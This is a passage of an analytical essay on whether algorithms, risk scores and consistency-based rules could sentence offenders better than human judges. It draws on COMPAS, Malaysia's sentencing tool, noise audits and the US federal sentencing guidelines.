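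A dispute about COMPAS shows that a tool's overall accuracy reveals little about whether it is fair. Pruss recounts that in 2016 ProPublica found the tool was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk and more likely to wrongly label white defendants low-risk. The company behind it replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true of the same tool, and deciding which one to use as a test of fairness requires a view about which errors matter.

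For algorithms that choose the sentence itself, another possible criterion is whether they give the same sentences as human judges, but this treats the judges' sentences as perfect. Suppose bias leads a judge to give an offender eight months when she would otherwise have given six. By this criterion, an algorithm that gives six months has made a mistake, even though the judge herself would have thought that sentence right without the bias. Judges also disagree with one another, so an algorithm can't match all of them.

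In this example, the correct answer is the sentence the judge's own standards would produce without the bias. Those standards can't supply a correct answer if they are too harsh, as many writers on punishment believe. Bagaric and Wolf point out that the United States imprisons nearly 700 people per 100,000, more than five times the average in other developed countries. A machine that matched American judges perfectly would leave that rate unchanged.

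In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, the philosopher Thomsen (2020) also objects to training sentencing algorithms on past cases. A program can learn to predict rain because weather records show whether it rained. Court records show which sentences judges gave, but not which were just. If courts have punished too severely for decades, Thomsen argues, a program that learns from their sentences will at best reproduce the injustice more consistently.

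By the remaining criterion, an algorithm is better than a judge if its sentences are better according to the best theory of punishment. This is hard to reject because it is nearly a tautology. It also handles the biased judge correctly if the theory favors six months. But philosophers don't agree on a theory, and most theories don't determine how much to punish. Retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve punishment, usually require harsher sentences for worse crimes. One month for theft, six for burglary and five years for rape would satisfy that requirement, and so would terms twice as long. Some retributivists have tried to link a scale of crimes to a scale of punishments, but none of these attempts is generally accepted. Theories that justify punishment by its consequences depend on how sentence length affects crime, and the evidence on that is still too uncertain to choose between six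 months and eight.

Keeping a human judge in charge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a judge would give eight months without an algorithm's advice and six with it. Nobody can tell whether the advice helped without knowing which sentence was better, and that is still unknown. A court that reviews a tool three years after adopting it has the same problem. People can still rule out absurd results, such as a life sentence for every tenth thief, without a complete theory of punishment. The difficulty arises with algorithms whose sentences look reasonable but differ somewhat from those of judges.

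### Whether the argument also counts against judges

Thomsen defends automated sentencing by arguing that a human judge also has to act on some view of what punishment is for, and that disagreement among theorists makes the judge's view just as doubtful as the one built into an algorithm. If nobody can show that an algorithm's six-month sentence is better than a judge's eight-month sentence, nobody can show that it is worse either. He adds that using an algorithm forces people to confront the disagreement, while a judge can pass sentence without stating a theory.

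He also suggests a way to act without resolving it. A court could give each theory a probability of being true and combine their recommendations. In his example, theories with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135, or about 101 days. Thomsen presents this as a simplification, because many theories treat too much punishment as worse than too little, and the right combination depends on how bad each kind of deviation is. His own numbers show how much this matters:

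| How bad it is to miss the right sentence | Best compromise |
|---|---|
| Grows with the square of the gap | 101 days |
| Grows in proportion to the gap | 135 days |
| Grows in proportion, and each day too many is twice as bad as a day too few | 30 days |

The second row gives 135 days because each day added between 30 and 135 moves the sentence away from a theory with a 45% probability and toward theories with a combined 55%. Each day beyond 135 moves it away from theories with a combined 70%. In the third row, the 45% counts double, and because 90 is more than 55, the sentence should stay at 30 days. The theories and their probabilities are the same in every row. An algorithm could do any of these calculations instantly, but somebody would have to choose the row and the probabilities.

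The lack of a correct answer favors neither judges nor algorithms. There are still reasons to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace judges, since a badly chosen weight in an algorithm affects every case it is used in, while a judge's mistake affects one offender. Such reasons support caution about change, but they don't show that judges sentence well, and they matter less where courts are clearly doing something wrong. Bagaric and Wolf cite a study of federal sentences from 2005 to 2012, which found that Black offenders received prison terms roughly 5% to 10% longer than white offenders who had committed similar crimes. People who disagree about the right sentence for those crimes can agree that the gap is unjust. Removing it would be an improvement, whether judges or a machine did so, unless the change made something else worse.

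The argument from missing criteria therefore goes slightly too far if it implies that no useful comparison is possible without a complete theory of punishment, since some comparisons are possible wherever the competing theories agree. Thomsen suspects that these theories will seldom all favor the same sentence, and he is probably right about the choice between six months and eight. A reasonable way to divide the burden is to ask anyone proposing an algorithm to name the improvement it would make and show that people with different views of punishment would accept it as one. Defenders of judges would then have to answer for failures in current practice that people with those different views would all recognize as failures.

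### Letting legislatures set the weights

Bagaric and Wolf propose that a legislature decide what punishment is for, publish the factors that count and the weight of each, and let a computer apply them. No one would have to discover the correct sentence. They argue that sentencing would then be easy to automate because a court has usually settled the facts by that stage. A judge would still decide any disputed facts before the computer set the penalty.

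They illustrate this with a scheme of their own. It drops both kinds of deterrence, because research suggests that harsher sentences do not reliably reduce reoffending or discourage other people, although having some punishment probably does. It keeps incapacitation only for serious sexual and violent offenders, and rehabilitation only as far as evidence supports it. The main consideration is proportionality between the punishment and the seriousness of the crime. The resulting terms are far shorter than the ranges in the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges:

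| Offense | Federal guideline range | Proposed starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary of a home | 24–63 months | 0–6 months |
| Robbery with a weapon | 46–162 months | 2 years |
| Trafficking large quantities of drugs | 235 months to life | 5 years |
| First-degree murder | Life | 20 years |

Aggravating and mitigating factors then raise or lower the term. Each has a maximum weight, and the computer uses half of it. For example, an armed robber might have planned carefully, pleaded guilty and have children who would suffer if he went to prison. The maximum weights are +10% for planning, −25% for the plea and −20% for harm to dependents, so the computer uses +5%, −12.5% and −10%. If it adds these together, it takes 17.5% off two years and imposes a little under 20 months.

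An advantage of this proposal is its openness. The robber can see how much his guilty plea reduced his sentence, and a voter who thinks 12.5% is too much can campaign to change it. A judge who arrives at 20 months by intuition gives neither of them such a specific figure to dispute. The published weights also provide a benchmark, because anyone can check whether the computer applied them correctly. That check doesn't show that the weights are right, but people in a democracy often accept a legislature's authority to settle such questions without believing that it always gets them right.

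Critics object that fixed penalties treat different cases alike. Bagaric and Wolf reply that nobody has shown that giving judges more discretion produces fairer sentences. They say defenders of discretion must show that important considerations arise which lawmakers could not have foreseen, and that letting judges respond to them does more good than the misuse of that freedom does harm. This is a fair demand, but a legislature that abolishes discretion should likewise have to show that such considerations are rare or that judges handle them badly. Bagaric and Wolf's scheme calculates sentences arithmetically, but it would still leave some decisions to people. As Thomsen notes about automated sentencing generally, prosecutors would still choose the charge, and judges would probably still decide whether a mitigating circumstance was present.

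Bagaric and Wolf would test the idea by estimating from about 150,000 recent federal cases how much weight judges give to each factor, then building those weights into an algorithm. They would run it alongside the courts for a year, compare the two sets of sentences, and judge whether the computer's were appropriate. But where the two differ, the comparison can't show which is better, because there is again no correct answer to check them against. They would also run a second algorithm based on the shorter sentences they favor, and use the gap between the two algorithms to measure how far their own theory departs from current practice.

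The shorter sentences come from their theory, not from the computer, which would apply harsher numbers just as consistently. Thomsen thinks this consistency in applying harsher numbers is the greatest danger. In many countries, politicians have won votes by promising severe punishment, and judges have used their discretion to reduce the resulting sentences. If those politicians set the algorithm's weights and judges lose that discretion, sentences could become harsher than they are now. He concludes that automated sentencing would be morally desirable in principle but may be wrong to attempt.

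### How a risk score can change the aims

The legislative proposal depends on someone openly choosing the aims of sentencing. Pruss, a philosopher of science, argues that risk tools can change those aims without anyone choosing to. She calls this *domain distortion*. Using an algorithm in a field changes the concepts, assumptions and goals that people there take for granted. Removing bias from the algorithm would not prevent this.

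Her clearest example concerns what punishment is for. When the US Sentencing Commission drafted federal guidelines in the 1980s, it had to consider whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve or reduce future crime. It avoided choosing by assuming that giving offenders what they deserve would also help reduce crime. It allowed criminal history to affect the sentence but excluded characteristics such as age and race, even where they helped predict reoffending, because they had little moral significance. COMPAS, by contrast, uses information about education, family relationships and social and economic circumstances. Such facts make sense as reasons for a longer sentence if the aim is to control crime, but little sense if the aim is to give people what they deserve, since nobody deserves more prison time for leaving school early. A judge who relies on a COMPAS score therefore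 moves toward crime control, perhaps without noticing.

Pruss also argues that risk tools presuppose *legal formalism*, the view that the law has one correct meaning which a judge can apply mechanically to the facts. Many legal scholars reject that view because they think judging always requires interpretation. This argument is less convincing, because a judge can treat a score as one piece of information without believing that it determines the right sentence, and sentencing guidelines can be just as mechanical. Pruss exempts guidelines because debates about formalism have traditionally concerned verdicts, not sentences, whereas a risk tool makes predicted future verdicts a factor in the sentence. Her argument about formalism therefore depends on her other claim, that risk tools blur the line between verdicts and sentences.

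The amount of distortion in practice depends on how closely judges follow the scores and how much they were already considering reoffending, which Pruss acknowledges are empirical questions. In a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing a risk score changed the judge's decisions only slightly. Early studies from Kentucky, which Pruss cites, found that judges overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so some judges do not simply defer to a tool. This evidence suggests that scores need not dominate judges' reasoning, but most of it comes from bail, and it measures individual decisions, which makes it harder to detect a gradual change in what judges regard as a good reason for a sentence.

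Pruss's objection about hidden aims largely doesn't apply to Bagaric and Wolf's scheme, because they say which aims they are dropping and why. Her objection is stronger against a court that buys a prediction tool and never discusses what its sentences are meant to achieve.

### Condemnation and public control

*Justice by Algorithm* raises an objection to sentencing by algorithm that would remain even if everyone agreed on the correct sentence. It imagines a Judge Judy, who considers each case and decides for herself, and a Judge Joe, who always follows a program that is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Offenders fare equally well in both courtrooms, so any difference between the two must come from something other than the quality of the sentences.

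The difference, on this account, is that Judy condemns the offender and Joe does not. The idea draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished punishment, which carries public disapproval, from mere penalties such as parking fines. When a court condemns a robbery, the victim learns that the community takes her rights seriously. But condemnation has to come from somebody, and Joe hasn't considered why one robber gets four years and another gets two, so the longer sentence doesn't express his view that the crime was worse. People can ask him to justify relying on the program, but he can't answer for each sentence as his own decision.

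One remedy would be to require judges to understand the program's reasons and make up their own minds. *Justice by Algorithm* supports this in principle but doubts that it would work reliably, since people tend to trust automated advice too much. It proposes a weaker requirement, *meaningful public control*, under which someone with the standing to act for the political community must have real control over each sentence and be morally responsible for it. That could be a judge or a public agency that designs the algorithm. A private company could design it under strict public instructions. A system would probably fail this requirement if its designers couldn't explain its recommendations or if a company built it to its own preferences.

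This objection therefore doesn't show that a human judge must decide every case. A legislature that published Bagaric and Wolf's weights might satisfy the requirement fairly easily, since everyone could see who had chosen them. It is less clear that condemning armed robbery in a statute achieves the same thing as condemning a particular robber in court. *Justice by Algorithm* accepts that designers can condemn implicitly, by building a program that predictably punishes some crimes more than others. That won't satisfy someone who thinks the victim needs a person to consider what happened to her. But condemnation is only one of several aims of sentencing. If an algorithm spared many offenders an unjust extra year in prison, it would be hard to insist that they serve that year so that a judge could condemn them personally.

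### The Malaysian sentencing tool

Courts in Malaysia use an algorithm that recommends sentences. A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reports that the system then covered two offenses in the states of Sabah and Sarawak, drug possession and rape, and was an effort to achieve "parity in sentencing". GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* reports that officials chose these offenses because a large amount of data was available. Plentiful data is a sensible reason to build a prediction tool, but it does not show whether past sentences for those offenses were just.

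Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019 and said it had removed race from the variables (Chandran, 2022, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). The court enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The system compares these with past cases and recommends a sentence or a range. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, infer from a published judgment that it may use linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods that estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome. The tool still uses nationality and occupation, which can be associated with race.

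In July 2021 Malaysia's federal judiciary announced that it would extend AI-assisted sentencing to lower courts across Peninsular Malaysia. *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2026) reports that the tool's recommendations there were based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. If judges on the peninsula had been more lenient, following the tool would have made their sentences more consistent with those in Sabah and Sarawak, but whether that was an improvement depends on which group of judges was right.

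Officials made consistency the measure of the tool's success. David Wong, then the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, promised that it would "lead to consistency of sentencing", according to SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site. The best-known figure about its performance instead measures how often judges followed its recommendations. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges in the two states did so in a third of cases, Chandran reports. In other cases, some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and some gave higher ones because they thought the recommended sentence wouldn't deter people.

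That figure is hard to interpret without a correct sentence to compare against. Judges may have ignored good advice in two-thirds of cases or corrected bad advice. A higher rate of acceptance wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. Hamid Ismail, a defense lawyer who thought the tool had recommended too harsh a sentence for his client, told Chandran that it "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its advice without question.

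The Oxford institute describes three cases that show how differently courts have treated the recommendations:

| Case | Recommendation | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, possession of 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months in prison | The magistrate imposed 12 months to deter others; the High Court reduced the sentence without explanation |
| 2021, voluntarily causing hurt | A fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | The magistrate imposed 1,800 ringgit |
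| 2025 appeal, possession of 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months in prison | The High Court upheld a sentence of 10 months |

The tool recommended the same term in both drug cases, although one man had seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. Their criminal records or other details might explain this, and both amounts were tiny. In the 2020 case, the magistrate thought deterrence required two more months. The past sentences in the training data probably already reflected some concern for deterrence, along with those judges' other aims, so he may have been counting it twice. He could also have been right that drug possession needed a stronger deterrent than earlier courts had imposed. The High Court gave no reasons for its decision, so it is unclear whether it rejected his aim, the length he chose or something else.

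Malaysia has described the system to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges". Judges therefore remain responsible for each sentence, but the advice is no easier to evaluate. Researchers also know little about how the people using such tools regard them. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) announced a project on this subject while the tool was still spreading across the peninsula. Interviews with judges could show whether they understand the recommendations and feel free to reject them, both of which matter for public control.

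*Beyond Black Boxes and Biases* proposes a different design, with a separate AI system for each sentencing factor and a judge who still makes the decision. Courts could test some of these systems by comparing an estimate of a victim's losses with receipts, or a prediction of reoffending with later records, at least for people the court releases. A system that rated how blameworthy Ray was could not be tested this way, and the judge would still have to decide how much his addiction should count.

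## Disagreement among judges, measured without a correct sentence

Malaysian officials wanted their sentencing tool to make sentences more consistent. Consistency is also the basis of an argument for replacing judges that seems to need no correct sentence. If ten judges give the same burglar ten different sentences, at least nine of them are wrong, whatever the right sentence is. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses such disagreements to argue generally against relying on individual discretion. Many of its remedies keep people in charge, but a fixed rule or an algorithm reduces disagreement the most, because it gives identical cases identical answers.

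*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* (2021), an essay by the same authors, explains the idea with a bathroom scale. A scale is noisy if it gives different readings when someone steps on it several times in a row, and its owner can discover this without knowing her true weight.

### Judges sentencing the same cases

A *noise audit* applies the same test to people. According to USApp's *Book Review* of *Noise*, the same people judge several cases, and researchers study how much their answers vary.

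Federal judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran an early audit on themselves. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, report that 50 judges received about 30 presentence reports by mail over six weeks. A presentence report describes the crime and the offender for the sentencing judge. Twenty of the reports came from real cases that represented the courts' usual business, and the judges disagreed widely about them:

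| Case | Most lenient sentence | Median | Harshest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in prison | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 20 years and a $65,000 fine |
| 4 | 4 years' probation | 3 years in prison | 7½ years in prison |
| 17 | 1 year's probation | 3 years' probation | 3 years in prison |

The spread came from judges across the group, not from a few eccentric ones. In the first case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender. Very few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, and experienced judges disagreed as much as new ones.

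The audit that Kahneman and his co-authors rely on was larger. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues sent interviewers to 264 federal judges in the autumn of 1979 and analyzed the sentences 208 of them gave to the same 16 imaginary offenders. Each description contained seven facts, such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the amount of money involved. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman said in an interview with the bank UBS that sentences for a single case could run from 15 days to 15 years.

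Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. Another 21% arose because some judges were harsher overall than others. The remaining 34% came from more specific patterns, mostly judges who reacted unusually strongly or weakly to a particular fact. For example, some judges saw a much bigger difference between bank robbery and fraud than others did.

Judges' answers on paper may exaggerate the disagreement in real courtrooms. The University of Cambridge reports that Uhl, a doctoral student there, calls such answers "cheap talk" because they have no consequences for the judge or any defendant. Judges in the 1974 study also made different assumptions about parole. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent difference in sentences to those assumptions. But they can't explain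 why judges disagreed about whether to imprison someone at all, and Clancy and colleagues avoided the problem by asking how long the offender should actually serve. The exact size of the disagreement is uncertain, but it was almost certainly large.

### Bias, variance and the average sentence

Even if most judges are wrong, a rule could be more wrong. The case for the rule depends on a statistical identity. Let x be one judge's sentence, m the average of all the judges' sentences, and t the right sentence. Then

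(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

In the average over all the judges, the middle term is zero, because the sentences above m and the sentences below it cancel out. This leaves

average squared error = variance + bias².

A noise audit can measure the variance in judges' sentences for the same case, which is the average of (x − m)², where x is each judge's sentence and m is the mean sentence. Nobody can measure the bias, m − t, without knowing the correct sentence, t.

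Suppose three judges give the same offender 3, 5 and 7 years. Their average is 5, and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or 2.67. The table compares their average squared error with that of two rules:

| Right sentence | Three judges | 5 years for everyone | 7 years for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.67 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 years | 2.67 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 years | 6.67 | 4 | 0 |

The five-year rule removes 2.67 of error in every row, so people can recommend it without knowing the right sentence. The seven-year rule is just as consistent, but it beats the judges only if the right sentence is longer than 5 years and 4 months. Its supporters therefore need to know that the right sentence is harsher than the judges' average, though not exactly how long it is. A rule closer to that average beats the judges over a wider range of right sentences. For example, six years for everyone beats them if the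 right sentence is longer than about 4 years and 2 months.

The argument therefore works without a correct sentence only if the average sentence stays the same. Judges can also reduce the variance without a machine. If three judges who reach their views independently average their sentences, the variance falls to about a third and the bias stays the same. Discussion may not be enough, though. Judges in the Eastern District of New York regularly conferred with colleagues before sentencing, but Partridge and Eldridge found that they still disagreed widely when each sentenced alone.

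### Squared error and a single right answer

The identity applies to squared error, which counts a sentence four years too long as four times as bad as one two years too long. If harm grows only in proportion to the gap, the five-year rule may gain nothing. When the right sentence is three years, the judges are wrong by 0, 2 and 4 years, an average of 2, and the rule is wrong by 2 every time. The rule can even make things worse, on the view that any punishment beyond what someone deserves is equally unjust, however large the excess. If the offender deserves at most four years, two of the three judges exceed that limit, while the rule exceeds it in every case.

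The argument also assumes that each case has one right sentence, which Clancy and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt. They asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four cases. No goal had majority support in 12 of the 16 cases studied. One case involved a young man with a long record who had been the main figure in a fraud worth less than $1,000. The 56 judges who answered split almost evenly among deterring him, deterring others, locking him up to protect the public, rehabilitating him and giving him what he deserved. In many cases, judges who wanted to protect the public gave the longest prison terms and judges who wanted rehabilitation gave the shortest.

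The judges named these goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been justifying instinctive decisions. But where the goals were genuine, a difference between two judges is more than measurement error. If the aims of punishment conflict, a five-year compromise between sentences of three and seven years may not be right under any of them. It is still unfair that a defendant's sentence depends on the philosophy of the judge he happens to get. A legislature could end that unfairness by choosing the aims, as Bagaric and Wolf propose, but it couldn't tell from the variance in sentences which aims to choose.

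A rule can also miss relevant facts. Suppose two burglars look identical in the court's records, but one planned the crime and the other gave in to pressure from his older brother. The right sentences are seven years for the first and three for the second. A judge who notices the difference gives those sentences and makes no error. A rule based only on the records gives both men five years, for an average squared error of 4. Someone comparing sentences in the records would count the judge's variation as noise. A noise audit avoids this mistake because every judge reads the same file, but for the same reason it can't measure what a rule would miss in real cases.

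### The federal sentencing guidelines

The United States tried to reduce noise with national rules. Marvin Frankel, the federal judge who chaired the subcommittee behind the Second Circuit study, had called judges' power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines limiting this power, and the guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge looked up the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal history in a grid with 258 boxes. Each box gave a range of prison terms, and the top was at most about 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range only in unusual cases or when a prosecutor confirmed that the offender had helped convict somebody else.

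The U.S. Sentencing Commission started from judges' past sentences. It analyzed 10,000 detailed presentence reports and additional data on more than 100,000 sentences. For each type of crime, it calculated the average prison term an offender was likely to serve and estimated how much aggravating and mitigating facts had changed it. It then set harsher terms where Congress had demanded them and where it believed judges had been too lenient, especially on white-collar crime. Without those increases, the guidelines would have resembled the five-year rule in the example.

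Anderson and colleagues compared judges' average sentences in 77,201 cases from 26 offices that assigned cases at random. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from about 17% in 1986–87 to about 11% in 1988–93. The difference in months fell by a smaller proportion, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

Comparing judges' averages misses some disagreement, because a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters can have an ordinary average. Partridge and Eldridge found that most judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others, so the averages probably miss much of the disagreement in both periods. The guidelines may therefore have reduced noise by more than these figures show. But the old parole system, which the reform abolished, had probably evened out some of the differences between judges, so differences in time actually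 served may have fallen by less than the figures show.

Average time served changed much more. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Impact of the Sentencing Guidelines on the Certainty and Severity of Punishment* (2004) estimates that the average prison time offenders could expect to serve rose from 26 months in 1986 to 59 months in 1992. The guidelines were only one cause. Offenders had previously served an average of 58% of their sentences, and now they had to serve at least 85%. Congress had also introduced long mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, and the mix of offenders had changed.

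Suppose the mix of cases had stayed the same and the old average of 26 months was right. An increase of 33 months then adds at least 33², or 1,089, to the average squared error. To offset that, the reform would have had to remove disagreement with a standard deviation of 33 months, which is more than the old average sentence. But if the new average of 59 months was right, the increase removed an error of the same size. Measurements of disparity can't show whether many of the old sentences were too short, as members of Congress believed, or the new ones were too long, as critics of the guidelines believed.

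Some critics argued that the guidelines had reduced disparity mainly by eliminating lenient sentences. In the example of the three judges, a mandatory minimum of five years would change sentences of 3, 5 and 7 years to 5, 5 and 7, reducing the variance from 2.67 to 0.89. But if the right sentence was three years, the average squared error would rise from 6.67 to 8.

Reducing judges' discretion also gave more influence to prosecutors, who choose the charges and decide whether to reward an offender's cooperation. In 1994, judges gave a reduction for cooperation in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania, according to Anderson and colleagues. The two districts may have had different kinds of cases, but their prosecutors also had different policies. In Connecticut, a committee that included the chief federal prosecutor had to approve every request for a reduction.

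In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court decided that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom to depart from them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, matched more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months before *Booker* and 5.3 extra months after the 2007 decisions. In the published version of the study, Yang (2014) also found that prosecutors seemed to consider who the judge was when deciding whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum, so judges may not be responsible for all of the disparity.

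Yang's results are good evidence that binding guidelines had kept judges' sentences closer together, but they don't show that sentencing got worse when the guidelines became advisory. If the right sentence is five years and binding guidelines make all three judges give seven, letting them go back to 3, 5 and 7 reduces the average squared error from 4 to 2.67, even though they now disagree. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing and 3% preferred the mandatory one, though the advisory system had also given judges more power.

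More freedom didn't increase disagreement everywhere. Law360, a legal news service, reported that in Oklahoma City the spread between judges fell from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17. Over the same years, the average sentence went from 1% below the guideline minimum to more than 19% below it. With only six or seven judges, chance may explain some of this. The narrower spread means less noise, but whether the shorter sentences mean less or more bias depends on whether one thinks the guidelines are too harsh or about right.

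Congress never replaced the advisory system, as *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* recounts.

### Replacing a judge with a model of herself

Guidelines pull different judges toward one standard. A *model of the judge* instead makes one judge consistent with herself. Like the equations for clinicians that Kahneman cited, it estimates from past decisions how much weight she gave to each recorded fact and applies those weights to new cases. In symbols, her decision is

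decision = (weight₁ × fact₁) + (weight₂ × fact₂) + … + remainder.

The model keeps the weights and leaves out the remainder. If the remainder comes from tiredness, mood or distraction, the model should do better than the judge.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with models of their judgments. The clinicians had used the results of a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models.

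Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed in 1979 that the models' success owed little to how the clinicians weighed the facts. On the same patients, formulas with random weights did about as well, at 0.30, as long as each fact counted in the right direction, and equal weights did slightly better, at 0.34. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. He also discussed research on 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used what they had recorded did predict survival.

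All of these comparisons used a diagnosis or a death as the correct answer, but sentencing has none. The weights also carry over any flaws in the judge's approach. If she adds a year whenever a defendant is unemployed, her model will too. A separate model for each judge would preserve the differences between judges. Clancy and colleagues did not measure how much a judge's sentences vary from one occasion to another, so we can't tell from their study how much noise such models would remove.

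### Scoring experts by their consistency

The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index* is an attempt to rate experts when no correct answers are available. James Shanteau and David Weiss, two psychologists, adapted it from a suggestion by the statistician William Cochran. An expert judges several different cases, each more than once. The index is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Discrimination is the variance between the expert's average answers to different cases, multiplied by the number of times she judged each one. Inconsistency is the variance among her answers to the same case. A good expert should notice differences between cases and give similar answers when she sees the same case again, so a higher score is supposed to be better.

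In an invented example, three judges sentence the same theft, burglary and robbery twice. Suppose the right sentences are 2, 4 and 6 years.

| Judge | Theft | Burglary | Robbery | CWS | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average, but variable | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Three times as harsh | 3, 9 | 9, 15 | 15, 21 | 4 | 83.7 |
| Steady, but punishes theft most | 5.5, 6.5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | **16** | 10.9 |

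For the first judge, the average sentences are 2, 4 and 6, so discrimination is 2 × 4 = 8. Inconsistency is 2, and the score is 4. Tripling every sentence multiplies both discrimination and inconsistency by nine and leaves the score unchanged, so a judge can be far too severe without scoring worse. The judge who punishes theft more than robbery gets the best score because he makes that mistake consistently.

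A low score is more informative than a high one. Someone who can't tell cases apart, or who answers the same case differently each time, is probably not a good judge of them. Weiss and Shanteau treat consistency and discrimination as necessary for expertise, but not sufficient.

The index is even less useful for comparing a judge with a machine. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same case, so its inconsistency is zero and its score is infinite, unless it gives every case the same sentence. A formula that based prison terms on the defendant's height would score higher than every human judge. A language model that reaches the same verdict on a legal case every time may deserve no more trust than that formula, unless we have another reason to think the verdict is right.

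### Uniform sentences that are too harsh

In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Ryberg questions whether uniformity is an improvement when most sentences are wrong anyway. Ryberg considers a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao for a program that would show judges how they and their colleagues had sentenced similar offenders. Judges could still depart from the program's figure, but Ryberg grants for the sake of argument that their sentences would probably cluster more closely around the existing average.

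People often object to disparity because they think punishment should be proportionate to the crime. Proportionality requires equal punishments for equally serious crimes. But ranking crimes doesn't settle how severe the punishments should be, so proportionality also needs an absolute standard for how much punishment a crime deserves. Andreas von Hirsch, one of its most influential defenders, held that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison. If he is right, moving sentences closer to the current average shortens some excessive sentences and lengthens others, and Ryberg sees no clear reason to call that progress.

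Squared error would supply a reason, because it gives the reduction for the most over-punished offenders more weight than the increase for the others. Ryberg considers a similar view in a footnote, where each additional day of undeserved prison is worse than the one before. He thinks it would be hard to defend and knows of nobody who has tried. This is a gap in the argument from noise, because applying the identity to punishment, as *Noise* does, requires some such view. The view has some appeal, because ten undeserved years for one person seem worse than one undeserved year for each of ten people. But the first year in prison may do the most damage to someone's job and family, which counts against the view.

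Ryberg also examines whether equal treatment could matter in its own right. If it always took priority over absolute proportionality, which means giving people the punishment they deserve, one thief's unjust 20-year sentence would require 20 years for the next thief. If proportionality always took priority instead, a tiny improvement in the average sentence would justify enormous disparity. The sensible position is to weigh the two against each other, but he finds that nobody has explained how. He is also cautious about the argument that disparity undermines confidence in the courts, because that depends on whether offenders and the public notice the disparity.

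These difficulties are less serious for Chiao's program than Ryberg suggests, at least if it doesn't change the average sentence. Suppose every sentence for a crime is too long, and the harm grows in proportion to the excess. Clustering the sentences more closely around the same average leaves the total harm unchanged. Anyone who gives equal treatment any weight of its own should then prefer the more uniform sentences, without having to decide how much weight it deserves. An exception is someone who counts only how many offenders receive more than they deserve, because clustering could push some of them over that limit.

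Ryberg's objection is much stronger when greater uniformity comes with a change in the average sentence, as it did after 1987. Somebody then has to decide whether fairer treatment between offenders is worth a given increase in severity, and that requires a view about how severe sentences should be. Even an advisory program could shift the average, for example if lenient judges followed it more often than harsh ones. A court using one could watch for this by publishing the average sentence for each crime and the spread around it.

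## Language models deciding a war crimes appeal

A judge hearing an appeal on a point of law has fewer aims to balance than a judge passing sentence. The two sides no longer dispute the facts, both cite earlier decisions, and the judge only has to decide whether the lower court read the law correctly. Of all judicial decisions, this kind should be the most likely to have a right answer that researchers could use to score a machine.

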